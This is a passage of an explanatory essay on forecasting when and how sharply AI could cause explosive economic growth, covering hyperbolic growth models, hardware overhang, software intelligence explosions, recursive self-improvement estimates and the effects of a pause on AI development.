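The AI arrives on the same schedule in every row, and only the forecaster's confidence in a large effect changes. Someone who expects AI soon but doubts that it will change the economy much can therefore give a late date for explosive growth. That view is almost the opposite of believing that the singularity will come later but have a larger effect.

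The choice of definition alone can also make a forecast both later and larger. An economy that grows by 30 percent in a year has also grown by more than 5 percent, so the first year of 30 percent growth can't come before the first year of growth above 5 percent. If one journalist quoted Barnett's date for 5 percent growth and another quoted his date for 30 percent, readers might think that two forecasters disagreed, with one expecting a smaller change sooner and the other a larger change later.

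Comparing people's dates for the same event avoids this mistake. Erdil and Barnett both gave a date for growth above 5 percent, and Erdil's is two to three times as far away, so they do disagree about timing. But that comparison doesn't show which of them expects the larger change, because 5 percent is only a minimum.

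## What does the long record of economic growth say about date and size?

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred years to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Another tenfold rise, to 30 percent a year, would be explosive growth, and it would come within decades if the intervals keep shrinking. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate a date from past growth alone, rather than from opinions about AI. Their curves all reach an infinite value, which is impossible, at dates ranging from 2026 to 3130.

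### Hyperbolic growth

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Let Y be output, g its growth rate, s a constant, and b a number for how strongly growth responds to size. Then:

g = s × Yᵇ

If b is 0, the growth rate never changes, so growth is exponential. If b is 0.5, an economy that is four times as large grows twice as fast.

A little calculus gives the time until output becomes infinite:

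1. Output rises at the rate g × Y, which equals s × Y¹⁺ᵇ.
2. The quantity Y⁻ᵇ shrinks as output grows, and reaches zero when output is infinite. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate −b × Y⁻¹⁻ᵇ × s × Y¹⁺ᵇ. The powers of Y cancel and leave −b × s, so Y⁻ᵇ falls by the same amount every year.
3. A quantity that starts at Y⁻ᵇ and falls by b × s a year reaches zero after Y⁻ᵇ ÷ (b × s) years. Because s × Yᵇ is today's growth rate g, this equals 1 ÷ (b × g).

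With b = 0.5 and growth of 3 percent, output becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.03) years, or about 67 years. The table shows that economy over time.

| Years from now | Growth rate | Size of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 |
| 33 | 6% | 4 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 |
| 63 | 60% | 400 |
| 67 | infinite | infinite |

Halfway to the end, growth has only doubled. Nearly all of the change comes in the last few years.

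If growth is 2 percent instead of 3, the singularity is 100 years away. The economy still passes through 30 percent growth on its way to infinity, so in this model slower growth delays the singularity without changing its size.

The equation also implies that the growth rate should keep rising. If it stays at 3 percent instead, a forecaster who redoes the calculation every year will always get 67 years, so the predicted date will move one year later every year.

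### Infinite population in 2026

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, fitted this equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Their best fit had b very close to 1, which means the population doubles each time the number of years left before it becomes infinite halves. The fitted population becomes infinite in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. According to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, they chose the exact day, Friday 13 November, as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

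The engineers expected growth to speed up because people can talk to each other and cooperate, which may make a larger population better at overcoming natural limits. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills.

The engineers' formula has since failed. It gives roughly 50 billion people for 2023, when the actual population was about 8 billion. But it held up well for a surprisingly long time. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway between the paper and its doomsday, the population was larger than the formula predicted.

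*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that the population growth rate peaked much earlier, at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and has since fallen by half. The formula required growth of about 1.7 percent in 1968, rising to 3 percent by 1994. Anyone who tracked only the number of people would have missed the formula's failure for about 25 years.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the pattern an economic explanation. A larger population has more people to think of ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. For most of history, better technology also led to more people rather than richer people, because population grew until it reached the limit of the food supply. Together these two assumptions imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so b is 1.

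Kremer tested this against population estimates going back to one million BC, and also compared societies that had no contact with each other. If ideas come from people, the larger societies should have advanced faster, and they did. This comparison is better evidence than a curve fitted to world population, because it could have failed even if world population had kept accelerating.

### What broke the loop, and whether AI could restore it

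In Kremer's account, more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. The loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children. Davidson dates this change to about 1880 in the leading economies. It came later for the world as a whole, where births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since around 1900, with no sign of acceleration.

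Alexander's *1960* (2019) describes the slowdown in population growth as the cancellation of the singularity, and adds that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. Davidson makes the same argument in more detail. If AI can replace people in both research and production, more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and so more output. Economists model this by treating AI as labour that can accumulate through investment.

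If that is right, the date depends on when AI can do the work of researchers, which we can't learn from population history. Such a loop did once make growth accelerate, but slowly. In the example with b = 0.5, growth takes 60 years to climb from 3 to 30 percent. A restored loop would bring explosive growth sooner only if it were stronger than the old one. It might well be, because a new researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, while a company can copy a program in minutes if it has the chips to run it.

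Davidson considers stagnation quite plausible without AI, because ideas seem to be getting harder to find and slower population growth will mean fewer additional researchers. Based on the historical data alone, he gives more weight to the steady growth of the past 150 years when predicting the near future, because those data are more recent and reliable. For the distant future, he gives increasing weight to the acceleration of the past 10,000 years, because that record is longer. This is close to the view that the singularity will come later but be larger, although he considers explosive growth by 2100 plausible rather than likely.

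### Roodman's date of 2047

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) applied the hyperbolic equation to world output instead of population, using estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019. Roodman, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the equation so that a plague or a lucky invention could affect all later output. His best estimate of b was 0.55, and the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way.

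That range covers uncertainty in fitting the model, but not the possibility that the model is wrong. Other choices of data gave medians of 2041 and 2060. The model also implies a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite, and nobody should be that certain about the economy.

Roodman also ran the model forward from 10,000 BC to see what other histories it allows. The median simulated history reaches infinity in 1527, so an explosion in 2047 would be about 500 years later than the median. In a sample of twenty, one history reached infinity by 3000 BC and some had not by AD 5000. So even if the model were exactly right, chance could move the date by thousands of years.

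Recent growth fits the model badly. Without the random shocks, a date of 2047 and a b of 0.55 imply world economic growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. But output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7 percent a year. Starting from 3.7 percent, the same formula gives a date of 2068. Roodman reports that growth since 1960 has fallen increasingly short of what the model predicts.

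He thinks the equation must fail before output becomes infinite, because inventions take time to spread and the supply of energy is limited. He takes the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could either grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. In one of his simulations, rapid growth uses up natural resources and output falls to almost nothing.

### Hanson's growth modes

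The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different model in 2000, in which the economy goes through a series of growth modes instead of accelerating smoothly. Growth is steady within each mode and far faster than in the one before. The table gives his estimates, with the last row worked out from the earlier speed-ups.

| Mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
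| Hunting | about 224,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 6 years | about 140 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern continues | about 9 to 16 days | 140 to 250 times |

A doubling every six years is faster than the world economy has grown so far, because in Hanson's model industry has not yet fully taken over. If we start instead from the 19 years that the last doubling took in Roodman's data, the next mode would double output every four to seven weeks. Even a doubling every seven weeks would multiply output well over a hundredfold in a year, far more than the 30 percent a year that usually counts as explosive growth.

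The model is much vaguer about the date. Hanson suggested only that a new mode might appear within the next century. As Roodman explains, all the modes in this model exist from the beginning, but each takes a different amount of time to grow large enough to measure. Farming was spreading in a few places long before it affected world output. Until a new mode becomes large, the economy keeps growing at its usual rate, so steady growth today is not evidence that the next mode is far away, or that one is coming at all.

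The estimate of size is also weak, because it comes from only two transitions, and their similar size may be a coincidence. Doubling every few weeks would also soon run into limits on energy and materials. Still, the Industrial Revolution looks more like a jump, as in Hanson's model, than part of a smooth curve, as in Roodman's. When Roodman fitted his model only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher each time than in at least 90 percent of the simulations.

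### Objections to the curves

The ancient figures are partly guesses. Roodman's figure for output in 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by an assumed income of 400 dollars a year. For most of the period before 1500, he estimated income from population, so his early output data are largely population data. Historians' estimates often agree, but partly because historians copied each other. The economist Brad DeLong also warns that this agreement doesn't make the estimates correct.

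To check how much these errors matter, Roodman raised and lowered the figures in proportion to their uncertainty, changing the oldest by a factor of about 2.7. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050.

A more serious problem is that the acceleration may not have followed a single curve. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2023, Yakovenko found that until about 1700 population followed a slower curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. Growth then sped up, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and the new curve pointed to 2030. A forecaster with perfect data in 1700 would therefore have been wrong by 1,100 years, because the data gave no sign of industrialization. Von Foerster and his colleagues, by contrast, claimed that Charlemagne could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years. After 2000 the population left the second curve as well.

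Critics also say that fitting a curve explains nothing. Roodman replies that his equation follows from standard growth theory if technology depends on investment, as machines and buildings do. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation the economy can add four units to each input, which raises each from 2 to 6 and output to 6 × 6, or 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

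Standard models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy invests in it. Roodman is right that this assumption is hard to defend over thousands of years. But the leading economies have grown steadily for more than a century, and his version of the theory doesn't explain that.

The physicist Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that nothing keeps accelerating, because natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. An S-curve looks exponential early on, but by the time the two differ by 15 percent, the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling and has only about a sevenfold rise left. Modis estimates that trends such as oil production and world population had at most a fourteenfold rise ahead of them when they began to affect society seriously. By comparison,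 world output rose about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019.

Modis is surely right that growth must stop somewhere, but an S-curve with a high enough ceiling could still include a period of explosive growth. Ceilings are also hard to predict. Modis thought internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, but more than 90 percent of Americans now use the internet. He also fitted an S-curve to American output and concluded that growth would slow progressively from 2013.

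Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, accepts the hyperbolic curve but draws the opposite conclusion from it. He reanalysed a list of milestones that Kurzweil had used, from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. Kurzweil called their acceleration exponential, but Korotayev found that a hyperbola fits almost perfectly and reaches infinity in 2029. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov gives 2027.

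The formula implies about one milestone on the scale of the Industrial Revolution per century around 1829, and one per year by 2027. Korotayev doesn't believe this will happen, and thinks the date marks the point when change begins to slow.

The near-perfect fit is less impressive than it looks, because people who list the great events of history tend to include more events from recent times, which they know more about. Such a list will seem to accelerate towards the time it was written, whether or not history really did.

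Several of the predicted dates are close together, which could look like independent confirmation.

| Source | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, AD 1 to 1958 | 2026 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 10,000 BC to 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |
| Korotayev | Kurzweil's milestones | 2029 |
| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047 |
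| Roodman | Population, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2175 |

But they are not independent, because most of them use overlapping population estimates, and before modern times output depended mainly on population too. Roodman's date is 128 years later when he uses population instead of output, because the fall in birth rates then has more effect on the result.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in modern data. He reasoned that computers and software could cause ever faster growth if they became good enough substitutes for other inputs, including labour. In that case, productivity growth should already be speeding up, and a growing share of national income should be going to the owners of capital.

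Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, because most of his tests came out negative. Productivity growth, for example, was not accelerating. Capital's share of income had risen, as the theory predicts, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away.

His data predate the current generation of AI, so they provide little evidence about what AI has done since. Tests like these could also miss the early stages of hyperbolic growth. In the example with b = 0.5, growth rises from 3 percent to only about 3.5 percent in the first ten years, and an ordinary recession could easily hide a change that small.

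## Would a later breakthrough be more abrupt?

In the growth models of economic history, a delay doesn't make the singularity any larger. But it might if AI is late because nobody knows how to write the software. Chips will keep improving in the meantime, so whoever finally solves the problem will have enough computing power to run many copies of the AI at once, and the change could be very sudden. People call this spare computing power a hardware overhang. The argument doesn't apply if something other than missing software causes the delay, and an early breakthrough could be abrupt too.

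### The argument from spare hardware

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a common argument that human-level AI should arrive early, before 2060. According to this argument, cheap computers will exceed the processing power of the human brain within several decades, and people will probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades after that. Vinge and others had argued along these lines.

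*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010), a blog post written the day after the two men presented their paper, explains what they thought was wrong with it. Sandberg accepted that computers would become powerful enough but doubted that the software would follow. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet AI had not improved nearly as much. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that take time, so ten thousand people researching for one year probably couldn't match a thousand researching for ten.

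Suppose first that hardware is the limit, and researchers know how to write the software but don't have a large enough computer. They will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a machine big enough to run it. That AI will take up nearly the whole machine, so a second copy will need a second machine. At first, the number of copies can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

Now suppose that software is the limit. Computers become powerful enough for human-level AI, then keep improving for years before anyone knows how to program it. When someone finds the missing insight, the first human-level AI needs only a small part of the available hardware, so its makers can use the rest to run copies almost immediately.

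In a made-up example, a computer that can run one human-level AI costs a billion dollars in 2030, but nobody finds the insight needed to build that AI until 2050. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it doubles ten times in between, so a billion dollars in 2050 buys enough to run about 1,000 copies.

| Length of the wait | Copies for the price of one, if hardware doubles every two years | If hardware doubles every four years |
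|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10 years | 32 | 6 |
| 20 years | 1,024 | 32 |
| 30 years | about 33,000 | about 180 |

The makers might instead run one copy much faster. Salamon (2011) points out that brains run at a fixed speed, whereas software can move to faster hardware. At a thousand times human speed, an AI would do a year of thinking in about nine hours.

Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early singularity that begins at the pace of hardware growth, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He found it "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity".

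He also thought the late kind was more dangerous. After decades of disappointment, most societies would be unprepared, and there would be little time to make the AI safe. The first group to succeed would gain a large advantage, which would tempt everyone to neglect safety. He suggested building institutions in advance and perhaps even slowing the improvement of chips, but he doubted that anyone would maintain expensive protections against something that seemed unlikely. Another option was to speed up work on brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a scanned brain on a computer. If that succeeded early, there would be less spare hardware. But slow progress in neuroscience could also delay brain emulation while hardware kept improving.

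### A bigger jump to the same place

Waiting makes the jump bigger, but it doesn't lead to more computing power than an earlier breakthrough would. Suppose someone in the example finds the insight in 2030 instead of 2050. A billion dollars pays for one copy in 2030 and about 1,000 copies by 2050, because hardware improves at the same rate in either case. Both worlds can then run the same number of copies, but the one with the earlier insight has also had twenty years of work from its AI.

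A sudden change can still be worse to live through. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the cost of adjusting to a new technology may rise with the speed of the change. Laws and regulators might fall behind, and a company or government with a slight technical lead could suddenly become far more powerful than its rivals. So the overhang argument supports the claim that a late singularity would be more disruptive, but it doesn't show that the economy would eventually be larger.

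Sandberg's account also contains a tension. If ten thousand human researchers can't do in one year what a thousand can do in ten, then a thousand copies of an AI researcher may not speed up research much either. Running the copies faster would shorten the thinking but not the experiments. Spare hardware would allow more experiments at once, although some can't begin until earlier ones have finished. The copies could quickly take over work that divides easily, such as translating documents, but whatever delayed the breakthrough might still hold back an intelligence explosion.

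### Late but smooth

A late but smooth singularity is easier to defend than Sandberg thought, because hardware can cause the delay too. Suppose human-level AI needs a thousand times more computing power than people expected. If hardware doubles every two years, the AI will arrive about twenty years late, but it will still fill the largest affordable machine, so there will be no hardware overhang.

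Sandberg assumed that chips would keep improving on schedule. Cunningham and colleagues list several reasons why computing power could grow more slowly, including shortages of electricity and investment. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

A slowdown in spending could also make a late takeoff slower than an early one. Suppose AI needs a thousand times more computing power to go from doing a fifth of all jobs to doing all of them. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At fourfold a year, a thousandfold increase takes five years. Most of that growth comes from higher spending, which can't grow faster than the economy forever. If spending stopped growing and computing power per dollar doubled every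 two years, the same increase would take twenty years. A breakthrough after the spending boom would start with more computing power, but that power would then grow more slowly.

### Is hardware the limit today?

AI companies now train their best models on about as much computing power as they can afford, which resembles Sandberg's hardware-limited case. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues on similar grounds that early AGI would be safer, because the overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later, and a smaller overhang favours a slower and more continuous takeoff.

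But a company can use all its chips and still need an insight. It might train ever larger models that all lack the same ability, such as learning on the job. If a new algorithm later supplied that ability, the company could use it with every chip it had bought in the meantime. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so five more years at that rate would increase it almost 400-fold, far more than the two-year doubling in examples like Sandberg's would.

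Today's AI also has an overhang that requires no waiting, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it would take about 33 years for better hardware alone to provide even 100,000 copies for the price of one. So even if training an AI took its developers' whole budget, they could still run many copies of it as soon as training ended.

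Copies of an AI may do less work than the same number of human experts. The first AI to match human experts might need to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. In that case, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect the time needed to fall soon afterwards, as the software becomes more efficient.

### If progress is gradual

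The overhang argument assumes that the chips have no comparable use until the breakthrough. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that this is unlikely. A slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the real thing, so people will build slightly worse AI before they build AGI. That weaker AI would transform the world before AGI arrived, and the economy would grow almost as fast as it would with better AI.

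Suppose the world's chips could run 1,000 human-level AIs, but people only know how to build weaker ones that do the work of 500 people. The missing insight would double the work that AI does. If the chips had been idle, the same insight would have raised AI's output from nothing to the work of 1,000 people. AI has mostly developed in the gradual way Christiano expected, with millions of people using weaker systems before stronger ones appeared.

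Even so, gradual progress in ability can have sudden effects. If people still have to do a tenth of the work in a research project, AI can make the project at most ten times as fast, no matter how many copies of it are running. That limit disappears when AI learns to do the last tenth.

Gradual progress can also be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. In a 2023 report, Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected AI far better than people within another year. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives his 80 percent range for the transition as 0.8 to 12.5 years.

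### An explosion without new chips

Sandberg expected an early intelligence explosion to be limited by the supply of chips. But AI systems might improve their own software so quickly that they don't need more chips. This is called a software intelligence explosion, and it could make an early singularity just as sharp as a late one.

Eth and Davidson explain the idea with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

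Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50 percent more than the last. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and the third just over a month. The doublings keep getting shorter, and the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice the work of the previous one, and slows down if it needs more.

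Economists describe this with r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of software needs twice as much research as the last, but there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the pace stays the same. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes one month.

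| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time until software is 32 times better | Time until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 9.9 months | never |
| 1 | the same | 5 months | never |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 3.5 months | 5.6 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

Physical limits would stop any real explosion before it became infinite. The row for 0.7 shows that progress could be very fast for most of a year even if it was slowing down.

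The estimates of r come from Epoch AI, which compared improvements in software with growth in the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson put the most weight on computer vision, where the central estimate is 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. So r is probably above 1, but it could easily be below. The computer vision estimate measures how efficiently researchers can train a system, whereas the toy model depends on how efficiently they can run one.

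A common objection is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. One estimate is that only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest into experiments. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips could each test very little. Erdil and others doubt that software alone could sustain an explosion.

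Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that there is a good chance this problem won't slow an explosion until its late stages. He and Eth note that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that a study of how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing power was inconclusive.

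If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, there is more reason to expect a late breakthrough to be abrupt. With more chips available, AI that arrived later could run many more experiments at once, rather than having to wait for scarce chips to run them.

Some algorithms also pay off only on large amounts of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a formula in which C is AI capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training:

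C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose a discovery raises A from 10 to 1,000. If hardware is scarce and T is 10, capability stays at 100, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better algorithms. If hardware is plentiful and T is 1,000, the same discovery raises capability a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000.

Some evidence supports a milder version of this. Algorithms for the first stage of training have improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale, but only about 1.5 times a year at small scale. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large machines because they expected to have them. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small machines.

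### How strong is the feedback now?

AI already speeds up AI research, but that alone doesn't amount to an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is accelerating the company's work but cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. It adds that AI that can do so is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the feedback is strong enough to make progress keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and multiplied three quantities:

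1. The return to research, which is essentially r. They put it at 1, because algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year while research effort had also roughly tripled.
2. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. This is the least certain of the three.
3. The effect of better algorithms on capability. They put it at 6.5 index points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, which means efficiency growing about 2.7-fold.

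Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1. With the first quantity at 1 and the third at 6.5, the second must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that a recent model made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The fourfold figure is thought very likely to be an overestimate, in which case the true gain per point is lower still.

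The result depends heavily on the first quantity. If the return to research were 1.4, the estimate for computer vision, the threshold would fall to 11 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a recent estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would be about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would exceed it. But a survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would amount to about 4 percent per point, below all of these thresholds.

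The feedback also appears to be getting stronger. Anthropic's models from 2025 did better than human researchers on the same kinds of research decisions about half the time. In April 2026, a newer model did better 64 percent of the time. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

In November 2026, after this calculation, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which favours an explosion more than the calculation does. But *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows why faster progress need not keep accelerating. In its model, progress accelerates only if each improvement helps produce the next one more than rising difficulty hinders it. AI could double the speed of research once, and progress could then continue at the new speed or gradually slow down.

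Some experiments suggest that AI runs out of easy improvements. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements at first, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human researchers' returns fell much more slowly.

Partial automation could also produce a short burst of progress instead of an explosion. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, training would still cost half as much as before. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms, where it can check its results easily, without becoming much better at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. An explosion in AI research could then have only a modest economic effect.

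Two of the paper's authors also discussed an earlier version in a note that METR (2026) published in July. They didn't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Would a pause build an overhang?

Some people oppose a pause in AI development because they think it would create a hardware overhang. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* warns that a ban on large training runs would directly create one. If chip production continued to grow 3.3-fold a year during a two-year ban, the world would have about 11 times as much computing power when the ban ended. Companies could then increase the size of their training runs 11-fold in one step, instead of gradually over two years.

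If researchers kept working on small models during the ban, they might also make algorithms three times as efficient each year. Together with the extra chips, that would allow effective computing power to jump almost 100-fold. But the AI that followed would probably be no more capable than the AI that would have existed on that date without a ban. The jump would be larger because the ban had delayed the earlier steps.

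The size of the overhang depends on what the pause covers. If governments limited chip production as well as training, the stock of chips would grow little or not at all. A slowdown would leave a smaller overhang than a complete stop. If training runs grew 3.3-fold over the two years instead of 11-fold, the remaining jump would also be about 3.3-fold.

A long pause might reduce chip production even if no rule limited it. AI companies pay for much of their hardware with money from investors, who expect better models and higher revenue. If investors believed a ban on large training runs would last ten years, they would have less reason to pay for chips. A short pause, or one that everyone expected to end soon, would affect their plans much less.

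The case against a pause also depends on when extra time is most useful. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so earlier AGI is worth accepting for a slower takeoff. That trade is reasonable if safety researchers need to study systems close to AGI, but less so if they can learn most of what they need from today's models, or if governments need several years to pass laws and train inspectors. Firms could also keep adopting existing AI during a pause, so some of the new chips would already be in use when larger training runs resumed.

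## Why do some economic forecasters expect late AGI and then explosive growth?

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect AI to transform the economy only once it can do nearly every kind of work, which they think will take decades. Until then, production will still depend on people, whose number grows slowly. After that, the economy will be able to build its own workers, whose output will pay for building more. This argument doesn't depend on a hardware overhang.

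### Twenty trillion dollars of remote work

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gives a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and a 30 percent chance that it happens within ten. He points out that no benchmark measures how close AI is to automating all remote work, so forecasters have to extrapolate some other trend. Extrapolating labour's share of the American economy would give a date a century or more away. Erdil prefers to use revenue, particularly that of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, because it sells to both AI laboratories and large technology companies and publishes results every quarter.

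He then needed to know how much revenue would correspond to full automation. He estimated it from wages:

1. Wages make up about 60 percent of American output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of wages. That comes to about 7.4 trillion dollars a year.
2. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a simple estimate for the whole world is four times as much, or about 30 trillion dollars.
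3. Most other countries have a smaller share of jobs that people can do from home, so he lowered the figure to 20 trillion.

In early 2025 Nvidia's annualised revenue (a quarter's revenue multiplied by four) was about 157 billion dollars, seven doublings short of 20 trillion. Erdil calculated that it would reach 20 trillion in seven to eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. But since early 2023 it had grown by a roughly constant amount, about 20 billion dollars each quarter. At that pace, reaching 20 trillion would take about 250 years, which Erdil considers far too pessimistic.

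He expects something in between, partly because internet companies grew very fast and then slowed. Their combined revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. Since 2000 it has doubled at most twice, after adjusting for inflation.

When revenue rises by a constant amount each year, its percentage growth rate halves with each doubling. Erdil instead assumes that the growth rate will fall by about 30 percent with each doubling. If the first doubling takes one year, seven doublings take about 26 years. Erdil says the exact figure isn't essential because any slowdown would put full automation decades away, but that claim is too strong. If the growth rate fell by only 15 percent with each doubling, the seven doublings would take 12 years.

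Besiroglu gave Patel another argument, based on counting abilities. Over about ten years, developers increased the computing power used to train AI by a factor of one billion to ten billion. AI gained roughly three major abilities in that time, which were playing complex games, using language and abstract reasoning. That is about one ability for every thousandfold increase. Besiroglu thinks AI may still need several more, such as staying coherent over long tasks and acting independently. But he sees room for only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase before AI takes up a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that would bring about one more ability. The count is subjective, however, since someone else could divide the same progress into two abilities or ten.

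Besiroglu also told Patel what would change his mind, such as an AI that could finish a newly released video game without having seen any guides to it, or OpenAI earning about $500 billion in revenue. Revenue of $100 billion would not surprise him much, and he gave it perhaps a 40 percent chance.

### Computing power and human brains

Erdil's second argument for a timeline of about 20 years compares the computing power of the world's AI chips with that of the world's human brains. He expects that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces. He bases this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the online research that OpenAI's Deep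 Research does. Erdil expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on tasks that evolution has better prepared people for.

A common estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data centre chips together could do about 4 × 10²¹, as many as four million brains. Erdil calculates that in 20 years, 10 trillion dollars of spending a year could buy enough computing power for about 10²⁶, roughly ten times as many as all human brains combined.

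This doesn't independently confirm the revenue forecast, because it also depends on how quickly spending grows. To match eight billion brains, computing power has to increase about 2,000-fold from its level in late 2024. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, that would take only about six and a half years, until 2031.

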